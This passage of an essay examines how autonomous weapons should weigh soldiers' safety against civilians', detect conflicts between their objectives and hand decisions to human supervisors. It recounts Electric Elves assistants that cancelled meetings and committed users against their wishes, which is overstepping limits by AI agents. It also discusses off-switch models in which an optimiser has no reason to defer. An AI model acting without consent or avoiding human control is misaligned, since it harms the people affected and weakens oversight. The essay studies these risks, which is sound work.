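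The fullest defence is Kasher and Yadlin's *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016). They argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and is entitled to ask why the state is risking his life. Defending his fellow citizens justifies the ordinary dangers of combat. They don't think it justifies extra danger for the sake of civilians whom the state doesn't control and has already warned, and whom the terrorists endangered by fighting among them. They compare two countries that treat their enemies equally lawfully, one of which uses its own soldiers as cannon fodder. If the ethics of war covered only how armies treat the other side, there would be no ethical difference between the two countries.

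Kasher and Yadlin expect soldiers to take the risks that the mission requires, and they reject the criticism sometimes made that their position demands zero risk to soldiers. They also want armies to warn civilians, obey the rule of proportionality and reduce harm further where this would not endanger the mission or the troops. They say Israel made more than 150,000 warning phone calls during its 2008–09 campaign in Gaza.

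The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that the relevant distinction is between combatants and non-combatants, whatever their nationality. In their main argument, as Luban recounts it, Hezbollah has captured an Israeli kibbutz. If the people trapped there are Israelis, the soldiers who retake it must accept some risk to spare them. Margalit and Walzer then replace the Israelis with American Jews who support Israel, then with Americans who came to protest against it, and finally with Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah brought in as human shields. The soldiers' fire is equally dangerous to all of them, and it's hard to say at which step the soldiers' duty to be careful would weaken.

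Kasher and Yadlin objected in The New York Review of Books in 2009 that a kibbutz inside Israel is under Israel's effective control, while Gaza isn't. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army in effective control of a place has no need to attack it. In their 2016 article, Kasher and Yadlin defined effective control as the ability to impose one's will, even through battle. That definition can cover the kibbutz even if the army has to fight there. But a powerful army might then have effective control of almost any town it chose to enter, and would owe the people there the higher level of care.

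The 2009 exchange was also about what it means to accept a cost. Walzer had argued since the 1970s that soldiers must take measures to reduce civilian harm even at some cost to themselves. Kasher and Yadlin accepted this but denied that the cost had to include danger. Margalit and Walzer replied, also in The New York Review of Books, that American forces in Vietnam had warned people to leave "free fire zones", but some stayed because they were old or sick, were caring for someone old or sick, or had nowhere to go. An army that wants to know whether civilians have left has to go and find out, which will probably put soldiers at risk.

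Kasher and Yadlin argue more convincingly when they ask what Walzer means by "some risk". If each commander chose a different level of risk, units would struggle to coordinate, and soldiers' chances of survival would depend on their commander's personal values. They also argue that separating terrorists from their neighbours before an attack gives up the element of surprise. Losing surprise endangers the mission, and Walzer himself says the extra risk must not do that.

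They also deny that soldiers are always safer than nearby civilians. Soldiers are the enemy's targets and face mines and booby-trapped tunnels, while civilians can usually leave or take cover. But Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, cites casualties in wars from Korea to Gaza as evidence that civilians face far greater danger.

Walzer's main reply is that Kasher and Yadlin are already committed to accepting some risk to soldiers, because proportionality will sometimes rule out the safest attack and leave only more dangerous ones. If Kasher and Yadlin refuse all additional risk, they have abandoned proportionality as a constraint. If they accept some, they can't say exactly how much any more than Walzer can, and he thinks it would be presumptuous for philosophers to try. Officers have to judge whether the danger to their troops is within an acceptable range.

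This reply seems right, and it narrows the dispute considerably. Kasher and Yadlin can still count soldiers' safety as part of the military advantage of an attack, which would allow more civilian harm when the alternative is very dangerous for soldiers. But Luban points out that if force protection always came first, a rule of proportionality would have no purpose. Both sides therefore need to decide how much risk to civilians is acceptable to reduce a given risk to soldiers.

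Luban proposes judging a tactic by the ratio of the extra risk it puts on civilians to the risk it takes off soldiers. His example, borrowed from Walzer, is Frank Richards, a First World War soldier whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first in case civilians were inside. Luban supposes that if Germans are there, the warning raises Richards's chance of death or injury from zero to 50 per cent. If civilians are there, they will be killed or injured unless he warns them. If both cases are equally likely, staying silent puts twice as much risk on civilians as it takes off Richards.

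Luban thinks large ratios are wrong because they treat the soldier's life as worth more than the civilian's, though he admits soldiers can seldom calculate them in practice. He answers the argument from loyalty by saying that a state has a special duty to protect its own people from the enemy's violence, but everyone has a duty to protect innocent people from violence they themselves cause. Soldiers may still take heroic risks for their compatriots, as long as they give foreign civilians the minimum care they would owe their own.

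The dispute is easier when only a machine is in danger, because no soldier is owed a justification when a drone is sent closer to check whether a house is empty. The dispute returns when the drone is guarding soldiers, and automation makes it harder to leave unresolved. Walzer can let an officer on the spot judge how much "some risk" is, but a weight or ranking in the software fixes the same answer for every mission that uses it. That would provide the consistency Kasher and Yadlin ask for, whether or not the answer was right.

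### Why proportionality resists a formula

The law only partly settles these priorities. Luban notes that the law of war does not distinguish between civilians by nationality, which counts against treating the Kasher and Yadlin ranking as an interpretation of the law. But the law doesn't define the "feasible" precautions that soldiers must take or specify how much risk they may transfer to civilians. Devitt describes proportionality as an assessment that commanders must make themselves, although international courts have developed a "reasonable military commander" standard for judging it.

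A formula would need a number for military advantage, and that number would keep changing. Destroying a bridge may be extremely valuable the day before an enemy column reaches it and nearly worthless the day after the column crosses. The bridge looks the same to a drone's camera on both days. Planners could update the number, but each update would require the same kind of judgment the formula was supposed to replace.

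Militaries calculate part of the comparison through collateral damage estimation. Planners examine the possible effects of different weapons and recommend ways to reduce the damage, according to Defense Daily. The US process also includes a no-strike list of protected places, and a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction (2015) covers how staff add entries, verify them and handle a change in a place's status. The training to qualify as an analyst takes five days under a 2026 Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus.

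The estimate covers the harm an attack may do but not the military advantage, so it can't show whether the harm would be excessive. It also depends on what the planners knew at the time. If a bus stops beside the target an hour later, an estimate based on an empty street is out of date.

Even the estimate of harm may be unreliable. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studies autonomy and civilian harm, told Defense Daily that predicted and actual damage differed, and that the Pentagon needed statistics on how well its tools performed. The Pentagon says its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates its method with data from strikes. Accuracy matters if software uses these estimates as scores. In the convoy example with the civilian weight doubled, raising the attack's civilian score from 0.2 to 0.35 would produce a tie.

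### Conflicts that planning can't remove

Some conflicts will remain because events don't match the plan. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. The system may also misread events that the plan did cover. In another of Devitt's examples, a sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence, but the truck is a cardboard cut-out designed to fool it. The system could then apply the wrong part of its directive, even while following the directive exactly.

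Other conflicts will remain because the priorities don't distinguish between the options, as in the original convoy case, where civilians were at risk either way. A hard limit on expected civilian deaths might rule out both firing and holding fire. The commander could write a more specific rule for aid workers and buses, but it won't cover every combination, and sometimes no ranking may seem defensible.

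Weighted scores hide conflicts between objectives because they nearly always produce a winner. If attacking scores 2.01 and holding scores 2.00, software that picks the higher total will attack without indicating that the choice was close. Planners who want a person to decide such cases have to specify in advance when the system should ask instead of acting on the total.

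## How a machine can detect that its objectives conflict

Detecting a conflict between a drone's objectives requires a separate test from scoring its options, and published proposals fall into roughly four types. Software can check whether any action stays within every limit, block actions that break a rule, look for the plan that breaks only the least important rules, or change the objectives' weights slightly to see whether the choice changes. The biggest weakness of all four is that they rely on sensor data about the scene.

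### Checking whether any action satisfies every limit

The simplest test requires a list of the actions the drone could take, a prediction of each action's outcome, and the limits the commander set. The software checks each predicted outcome against every limit and keeps the actions that pass. If none passes, the limits conflict and the software alerts the supervisor.

On the convoy road, the inputs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

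| | Expected deaths on the bus (limit 1) | Chance of a bomb reaching the convoy (limit 10%) | Delay (limit 20 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at the truck | 8 | 2% | 5 minutes |
| Hold fire and drive on | 1 | 30% | none |
| Turn into the side street | 0 | 5% | 15 minutes |

Turning into the side street meets all three limits, so the objectives don't actually conflict. If something blocks the street, no action meets all three. The software can then drop the limits one at a time to find which of them conflict. Dropping the limit on delay doesn't help, but dropping either of the others makes an action available, so the software can alert the supervisor that the limits for the bus and the convoy conflict.

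The check depends on a complete list of actions. If the list left out the side street, the software would report a conflict that a driver could resolve by turning onto it. The check can also miss conflicts, because an action that falls just inside every limit passes without an alert, even if a thoughtful officer would want to discuss it.

The check can never find a conflict if all the limits restrict the use of force, because a drone that holds fire breaks none of them. The commander also has to set a limit on the danger to the convoy. Otherwise the software will treat holding fire as acceptable no matter how many people it leaves exposed.

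### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, addressed this problem by giving his software duties as well as prohibitions. His "ethical governor" sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out. He and his colleagues built a prototype and ran it on a simulated drone.

The governor receives a proposed attack, along with statements about the scene, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It first checks these against the prohibitions in the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it would break any of them. It then checks whether the rules of engagement oblige the drone to attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that permission to use lethal force isn't enough. If there is an obligation, the governor looks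 for the least destructive way to carry it out and checks the expected damage against a table of acceptable damage for a target of that importance. Finally, it either permits the drone to fire or blocks the attack and reports any rule the attack would have broken.

One test scenario came from a 2006 news report about Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The rules obliged the drone to attack the fighters but prohibited attacks near cultural property. The governor blocked the attack because Arkin had already settled that prohibitions override obligations. In the terms used earlier, this was a ranked conflict, so no one had to decide which rule to follow.

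The governor is less useful when objectives cannot be reconciled. Arkin and his colleagues want a robot to value civilian lives above its own existence, but they also allow it to defend soldiers under attack. If a prohibition blocks that defence, the governor reports the prohibition, but the published procedure has no step for estimating what will happen to the soldiers. The damage table also obscures conflicts, because it reduces proportionality to a lookup. Its values were hypothetical, but any such table returns an answer in close cases as readily as in easy ones.

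A person can override the governor in either direction:

| Governor's setting | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The weapon can't fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The weapon can't fire |

Arkin and colleagues make it much easier to stop an attack than to start one. The operator can withdraw permission to fire immediately from the console. Overriding the governor to fire requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and acknowledge an explanation of each rule the attack would break, and the system then notifies higher authorities. The researchers still generally recommend against using this override and think it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system can only err towards not firing.

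The table is also dangerous because an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. If the operator overrides permission to fire, and a second later new evidence leads the governor to withdraw permission too, the table, read literally, lets the weapon fire. The two-person rule should prevent this, but a separate command that always means stop would be safer.

### Breaking the least important rules

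Engineers working on self-driving cars have a similar problem. A car that is never allowed to cross a solid line will get stuck behind a broken-down van. In minimum-violation planning, the software can break rules when it has to, and it searches for the plan that breaks the least important ones.

Andrea Censi and colleagues developed a general method for detecting conflicts between objectives in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that measures how badly a plan breaks it, with 0 meaning not at all. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority, though engineers can leave some pairs of rules unranked. In an example from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), avoiding a collision outranks using the turn signals correctly.

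*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines plan *x* as at least as good as plan *y* if, for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-priority rule *r′* with *r′*(*x*) < *r′*(*y*). This means *x* may break a rule more badly than *y* only if it breaks a more important rule less badly.

Suppose rule C covers harm to civilians, rule F covers harm to soldiers, and C outranks F. Firing breaks C by 0.8 and F by 0.1, while holding fire breaks C by 0.1 and F by 0.7. Holding fire passes the test because it is worse on F but better on C, which ranks higher. Firing fails because it is worse on C and no rule outranks C, so the drone holds fire.

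If neither rule outranks the other, both plans fail the test, and the rulebook provides no basis for choosing between them. This is very close to the definition of an irreconcilable conflict, so software could use it to trigger an alert. In the six-rule example in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), neither of the two most important rules outranks the other.

Engineers could easily remove the trigger by accident if they gave C and F equal priority, which sounds much like leaving them unranked. Leaving them unranked means that nobody has authorised trading soldiers against civilians, but software often combines rules of equal priority into one number, which allows that trade. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), for example, compares options by the worst violation among such rules. Holding fire would then win, with a worst violation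 of 0.7 against 0.8, and the software would not alert the supervisor.

Software can also fill in a partial ranking in every possible way and compare the results. If all the complete rankings put the same plan first, the missing priorities don't matter. If the results differ, as they do for C and F, a person has to decide. The number of possible rankings grows quickly, though, and five unranked rules allow 120.

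Most planners of this kind are supposed to keep going without help. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) simulates a traffic jam in which a car can't obey the rule to reach its destination because a stationary vehicle is there. The car can wait behind the traffic or move into the free lane, which breaks a less important rule about staying in lane. Changing lanes is the better choice under the ranking of the rules, and the paper's method does so. An older method, with the same ranking and the same number of computing steps, stayed behind the stopped vehicle. A commander who approves a ranking therefore can't be sure that the software will find the best plan under it in the time available.

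### Changing the weights slightly

With weighted scores, the software can detect a conflict by checking whether the top-scoring option depends on the exact weights. Staff enter each weight and a reasonable range around it. The software recalculates the scores across that range and alerts the supervisor if the top-scoring option changes. In the earlier scoring example, the choice switched at a civilian weight of about 1.57. The software would raise an alert if staff had set the weight at 1.5 and allowed 10 per cent either way, but not if they had set it at 2 with the same allowance.

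Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, show how much can depend on the weights. They compared two sets of simulated situations for an autonomous weapon to find out which suited it better. The first averaged 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and the second averaged 8 and 10. Three formulas for setting the weights gave these totals:

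| Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

A sensitivity test can show that a choice is close, but not that the weights are badly wrong. If *w* is the weight on force protection, the totals are 15*w* + 4(1 − *w*) and 8*w* + 10(1 − *w*), which are equal when *w* is 6/13, or about 0.46. Lowering *w* from 0.5 to 0.45 would therefore reverse the result, and the test would detect this. But when *w* is 0.07, changing it by 0.05 in either direction makes no difference, so the test would reveal no problem even though the other two formulas give the opposite answer.

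The formula behind the weight of 0.07 also seems a poor way to decide how much civilians matter, because it gives more weight to an objective when the simulation data differ more from an expert's expectations. For proportionality, the expert expected the variation to divide between the two sets as 0.1 and 0.9, and the simulation gave 0.2 and 0.8. If the expert had guessed 0.2 and 0.8, the formula would have put all the weight on force protection.

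Akay and colleagues designed the formulas mainly for testing, with a commander making the final choice. They also suggest that an autonomous system could derive its own weights from them before deciding whether to fire. A sensitivity test would then depend on weights that no commander had chosen, so commanders should at least set the permitted range of weights.

### Uncertainty is a different problem

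All of these tests start from a description of the scene, which may be wrong. Engineers have other methods for estimating how reliable the description is.

Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to each label. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the software is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the vehicles it labels "truck" with 80 per cent confidence should be trucks. Calibration can fail on scenes unlike those used to check it. Engineers can add a test that measures how much a new image differs from the training images and triggers a warning if the difference is too large.

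Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a list of plausible ones. Engineers might take 99 labelled images that they kept out of training and use the software to score how poorly the correct label fits each one. If they want the list to contain the correct label 90 per cent of the time, they use the 90th smallest score as a cut-off. (With *n* images and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.) For a new image, the software lists every label that scores no higher than the cut-off.

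The list will contain the correct label at least 90 per cent of the time, provided the new images come from the same mix as the 99. That is a big assumption in war, where the enemy may disguise vehicles or bring new ones. The guarantee is also only an average, so the list could include the correct label for nearly every truck but omit it for most ambulances if ambulances were rare.

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) argue that AI in weapons must be able to indicate low confidence and can't simply freeze. But low confidence doesn't mean that the objectives conflict. A ship's sensors may be unable to tell whether a floating object is a mine or a barrel, but the captain can steer around it and lose nothing. High confidence doesn't rule out a conflict either. If the drone on the convoy road were certain that the truck carried a bomb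 and the bus was full, its objectives would still conflict.

The two kinds of test are most useful together. Software can run the conflict test for each label on the list. If the truck may be carrying either a bomb or furniture, the objectives conflict only if it is carrying a bomb, and the system should tell the supervisor about that possibility. A system that considered only the most likely label might miss the conflict.

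### Civilians the sensors miss

Suppose a family is sheltering in a building beside the target, and neither the drone's sensors nor its intelligence reports show anyone there. The drone finds an attack that is within every limit and breaks no rule about civilians. Changing the weight on civilian protection makes no difference, because attacking and holding fire appear equally safe for civilians. The software may also assign high confidence to everything it does detect. It finds no conflict and sends no alert, so the supervisor cannot tell this case from one where the building is empty.

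The central weakness of conflict detection is that a machine can miss people who are present, and a better test for conflicts can't fix that. In Akay and colleagues' scenario, neither the weapon's sensors nor outside intelligence detects any civilians, but the researchers assume that the software would find only 92 per cent of the non-combatants present, so it would miss a lone person 8 per cent of the time. If it missed people independently, it would overlook everyone in a group of five only about three times in a million. But five people behind the same wall are hidden together, so the real risk could be close to 8 per cent or much higher.

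People have the same weakness, as the strike in Kabul showed. Planners could require software to assume that somebody is inside any building it hasn't been able to check. They could also have it report which parts of the area it hasn't seen, so that nobody mistakes "no civilians found" for "no civilians". Both measures would produce more alerts, many of them about empty buildings.

### How many alerts would be real

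Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if real conflicts are rare. Suppose 20 of a drone's 1,000 encounters involve a real conflict. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No real conflict | 49 | 931 | 980 |
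| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts, about 27 per cent, flag real conflicts. Catching every real conflict would raise this share only to 29 per cent, while halving the rate of false alarms would raise it to about 42 per cent. This matters because supervisors who get too many false alarms may stop taking alerts seriously.

The two missed conflicts are harder to deal with, because they look the same as the 931 encounters in which the detector was right to stay silent. There could also be many more than two, since engineers may have measured the 90 per cent in tests where the civilians were visible. If civilians are hidden in half of the 20 real conflicts, the detector catches about 9 and misses about 11, and its alerts look much the same as before. A commander can count false alarms as they happen, but may learn of missed conflicts only after an attack, if anyone investigates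 it.

### What DARPA has tested

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded two programmes on difficult decisions by machines. DARPA (2022) launched the first, In the Moment, to measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of trusted people when competent people disagree on the right answer. DARPA (2023) planned to begin with medical triage in small military units and then move to mass casualties.

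The triage dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) mostly tests one trait at a time, such as aversion to risk. A demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025) illustrates matching a model to a trait. A thief and a person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. The ordinary model settles the dilemma itself by treating the thief first. After the researchers set the model to give great weight to moral desert, it still decides by itself but treats the other person first.

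The programme's evaluation team tested whether 64 military medical staff trusted software that shared their priorities, and McVay, de Visser and colleagues report the results in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. One of the traits matched was how far a person favours patients from their own unit, which is close to the dispute about soldiers and outsiders. Participants chose the matched software over an ordinary version in 85 per cent of forced choices. Matching correlated only weakly with trust, at about 0.22, and so accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in it. Neither result shows that the decisions were better, since a medic who unfairly favours his own unit may well prefer software that does the same.

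The second phase began in April 2025 and turned to cybersecurity, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by Kitware, one of the companies involved. This phase deals with trade-offs between several traits that may conflict, but its aim is to let people delegate decisions to software with no human on the loop. In Kitware's method, a language model rates how well each option reflects the traits, and a formula picks the option closest to the target. Like a weighted score, the formula can pick an option even when the traits conflict badly.

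DARPA's other programme, ASIMOV, concerns autonomous weapons directly, though it doesn't build them. According to DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the goal is a benchmark that measures how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a weapon is to handle it. Under the 24-month plan, DARPA judges each benchmark by how many situations it can assess, how much its scores change when a situation changes slightly, and how few measurements it needs. In December of that year, DARPA (2024) reported that it had awarded seven contracts. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said they didn't know whether what they were trying to do was possible.

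*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that probably came out of ASIMOV. The paper doesn't name the programme, but DARPA funded the work, several of the researchers are at Kitware, which holds an ASIMOV contract, and the benchmark uses the "autonomy readiness levels" that DARPA had proposed. The researchers tested a simulated drone in 215 set-ups where it searched for military targets such as a mobile radar.

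The drone recognised civilians and enemy forces well and usually completed its mission. But it did badly on a requirement not to mark targets near bystanders, even in easy set-ups, and the researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. The software evidently has to connect the presence of civilians with what it is about to do, as well as recognise them.

REBAR's main examples of ethical difficulty are rain, fog, altitude and clutter, which make things hard to see but don't by themselves bring objectives into conflict. DARPA had wanted to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations rather than how well they detect objects. Failing a task can also raise a REBAR score. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a drone that passes two tasks, rated 30 and 80 for difficulty, scores 30. If it fails the easier task, that task is no longer counted and the score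 rises to 80. The failure appears only in a separate confidence figure, which falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

A robot-safety benchmark also called ASIMOV, but unrelated to DARPA's programme, comes closer to testing conflicts between instructions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes dilemmas modelled on Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in which a robot faces competing objectives. The questions are multiple choice, with two or more answers, so they show which option a model picks once someone has pointed out the dilemma. A drone on the convoy road would have to detect the conflict by itself and alert its supervisor. None of the results from In the Moment or REBAR described here measures how often software does that.

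## Deciding when to hand the decision to a person

When a drone detects a conflict between its objectives, alerting the supervisor helps only if she can answer in time and is likely to choose better than the software would. Waiting also has a drawback, because the truck keeps moving. One of the most detailed theories of this trade-off comes from work on software that rescheduled office meetings.

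### What asking is worth

Earlier systems mostly followed a simple rule, such as handing over the decision whenever the software was uncertain or a mistake could do serious harm, and then waited for an answer. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) argue that software should plan further ahead with a "transfer-of-control strategy". For example, the software might ask the user, wait five minutes, and decide for itself if no answer has come.

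The value of a strategy depends on how good the resulting decision is likely to be, how likely a reply is at each moment, and what waiting costs. The general formula is:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt, for all t from 0 onwards

EU is the strategy's expected utility, or average value. P(t) is the probability density of getting a decision at time t from whoever has control then, Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, and W(t) is the value lost by waiting until then. For each time a decision might arrive, the formula subtracts W(t) from Q(t) and weights the result by P(t).

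If the software asks a person and takes the decision back at time T, the formula splits in two:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [H(t) − W(t)] dt, for t from 0 to T, plus N(T) × [A(T) − W(T)]

Here H is the quality of the human's decision, A is the quality of the machine's, and N(T) is the chance that no reply has come by time T.

A simplified case needs no integrals. Suppose the person would make an acceptable decision with probability 0.9 and the machine with probability 0.6, and waiting costs 0.1 whether or not a reply comes. If the chance of a reply is 0.7, asking is worth:

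0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.71

Suppose that acting alone is worth 0.60 to the machine, that a supervisor makes acceptable decisions 90 per cent of the time, and that waiting for a reply subtracts 0.10 whether or not one comes. If no reply comes, the machine acts alone. The machine should ask when the chance of a reply, multiplied by the gap in quality between the supervisor's decisions and its own, exceeds the loss from waiting. With these numbers, the chance has to be above one third. If it is only 0.3, asking is worth 0.59, slightly less than acting alone. Availability can therefore matter more than skill. A supervisor who makes acceptable decisions only 80 per cent of the time but always answers would make asking worth 0.70.

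Software can also change the plan to give a person more time to reply, though the change has drawbacks. For example, an office assistant can delay a meeting, and a convoy can slow down. In one version of their model, Scerri and colleagues found that this is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the person is about to answer anyway or can't be reached.

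Under the same model, the software should take the decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the person's decision over its own. On the convoy road, this will happen because the danger rises steeply as the truck gets closer. The commander needs to have decided beforehand whether the drone's fallback action is to fire or hold.

### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed the theory after their first attempt went badly. Their research group at the University of Southern California used a system called Electric Elves, in which each person had a software assistant named Friday. Friday tracked its user's location, and if the user seemed likely to be late for a meeting, it could notify the other assistants or reschedule. According to a retrospective on the project in the AI Incident Database, the researchers had set out to study coordination among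 software agents and hadn't anticipated several questions, including when an agent should act alone.

In the first version, Friday learned from its user's past answers which decisions to make and which to hand over. When it handed one over, it waited indefinitely. Colleagues sat in the meeting room while Friday waited for a reply from someone who wasn't there to give it. The researchers added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted by itself. This helped at first, but once the system was running around the clock it produced some spectacular mistakes:

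- One Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit expired and forced it to choose.
- A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
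- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time limit expired.

The formula helps explain why a fixed time limit was a poor fix. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their workstations, but about an hour on a handheld device. If replies follow the exponential pattern that Scerri and colleagues assume, a five-minute limit would catch about 63 per cent of workstation replies but only 8 per cent of handheld ones. The limit was tolerable when Friday's own decision would be about as good as its user's, but disastrous when the user's would be ten times better.

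The replacement calculated the best action by taking into account where the user was, how soon the meeting was and what Friday had already done. It also ruled out delaying the same meeting four or more times. About ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, Friday made at least half of the delays without being told to. Scerri and colleagues report that its decisions were consistently sensible, but they were judging their own system in their own office, where mistakes could at worst annoy a director.

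Research on this approach soon moved closer to weapons. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applied transfer-of-control strategies to many drones and a few people. *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions* (Scerri, Liao and colleagues, 2004) used 200 munitions that hunt for ground targets to illustrate algorithms for sharing information and dividing up roles.

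### The formula needs a single scale of value

The calculation adds and subtracts decision quality and the harm from waiting, so it has to express both in the same units. This is reasonable for meetings, where the only things at stake are wasted time and irritation, but in an irreconcilable conflict nobody has agreed on a common unit.

The 0.9 in the simplified case is the chance that the person makes an acceptable decision, which depends on having a standard for what is acceptable. Without an agreed ranking of the objectives, two good officers could give different answers, and 0.9 would measure only how often the supervisor agrees with whoever marked the test.

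The penalty for waiting has the same problem. Waiting mostly endangers the convoy, while a hasty decision to fire endangers the bus. To set the penalty at 0.1, someone has to decide how much danger to the convoy equals a given loss in decision quality. If staff gave the convoy's danger two and a half times as much weight, the penalty would be 0.25. Asking would then be worth 0.56 even with a 0.7 chance of a reply, and the machine would act alone. The disputed ranking of soldiers and civilians would again be built into a parameter, this time in the handover software, where a commander is even less likely to look for it.

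So the formula can't settle the dilemma, and it shouldn't be used to decide whether a person gets to settle it. It can still help time the handover, which depends on how long a reply is likely to take, whether the supervisor is free and how much time slowing the convoy would gain. These are factual questions, and people who disagree about how to weigh soldiers against civilians can agree on the answers.

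Scerri and colleagues offer a way to separate the two. Their users could forbid Friday from doing anything except ask in certain situations, and the software then looked for the best strategy that obeyed the ban. A commander could similarly forbid a drone from resolving an irreconcilable conflict on its own. The ban also affects earlier decisions, because if every action in a situation is forbidden, the planning method treats the situation as forbidden and rules out any action that might lead to it. A drone using this method might have to warn the supervisor before the convoy entered a narrow road, while there was still time to take a different route.

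### Forty seconds, step by step

A time budget shows whether a handover is possible. The figures below are illustrative, not measured. Experiments on how quickly people take over from automation would be a better basis for real figures. The forty seconds begin when the truck starts towards the convoy.

| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The drone detects the conflict | 4 | 4 |
| The alert crosses the link and appears on the display | 2 | 6 |
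| The supervisor notices it | 3 | 9 |
| She understands the situation | 15 | 24 |
| She decides | 8 | 32 |
| Her command reaches the drone and takes effect | 2 | 34 |

The handover finishes with six seconds to spare. But if the supervisor is busy with another drone for the first 12 seconds after the alert appears, the handover takes 46 seconds and her command arrives too late. Even if the drone detected the conflict instantly, the remaining steps would take 42 seconds, and her command would still arrive two seconds too late. Understanding is the longest step, so shortening it could save more time than a faster radio link.

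Six seconds is also a thin margin because the forty seconds is an estimate. A truck moving at 10 metres per second takes forty seconds to cover 400 metres, but only about 27 if it speeds up to 15 metres per second at the start. A handover that was feasible when the drone raised the alert may no longer be feasible before the supervisor finishes reading the alert.

The chance of a reply in the formula is the chance that all these steps finish in time. Suppose the supervisor is busy 30 per cent of the time and otherwise always answers before the deadline. The chance of a reply is then 0.7, and a drone that always asks gets the earlier value of 0.71. A drone that can tell whether she is busy can ask only when she is free, which raises the value to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74.

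That improvement comes from letting the machine decide whenever the supervisor is busy, and a commander who wants a person to make these choices would object to that. A better use of the same information would be to send the alert to a second supervisor or slow the convoy immediately. The average of 0.7 may also be misleading, because an ambush is likely to trigger alerts from several drones at once, so the supervisor is most likely to be busy when a handover matters most.

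Giving the supervisor eight seconds to decide assumes that she is willing to overrule the software. Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, expect people to become more hesitant to intervene as autonomous weapons become more accurate. They want armed forces to encourage intervention when circumstances call for it, but also to hold people responsible for unjustified interventions that made things worse. They would excuse a justified intervention that turned out badly. Still, the supervisor can't know in eight seconds how an investigator will judge her reasons, and worrying about blame could easily use up the six seconds she has left.

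Another way to gain time is to warn the supervisor before the conflict is certain. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend a similar warning when automation is starting to have trouble. In their example, an uncrewed boat increases its engine power to make up for seaweed around the propeller. It stays on schedule, so the supervisor sees nothing wrong until the engine reaches its limit and the boat suddenly fails. Cowen and Williams want the boat to report that it is compensating and how fast the problem is growing.

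A drone could likewise tell the supervisor that a truck is approaching and a bus is nearby before it knows whether the side street is blocked. She could then start the 15 seconds she needs to understand the situation while the drone is still checking. But she would also get more alerts about trucks that turn out to be harmless, and most alerts from a detector like the one described earlier are already false, so a quiet change on the display may be a better first warning than an alarm.

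### Why an optimiser may have no reason to ask

So far the drone has handed the decision to a person because someone designed it to. If handing over is just one of the options the software scores, the software will choose it only when doing so raises the score, so it often won't hand over.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to analyse when a robot should hand a decision to a person. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person, who either allows it or switches the robot off. The action has a positive or negative value to the person, and switching off has a value of 0. The robot is built to maximise value to the person, but it may not know the action's value.

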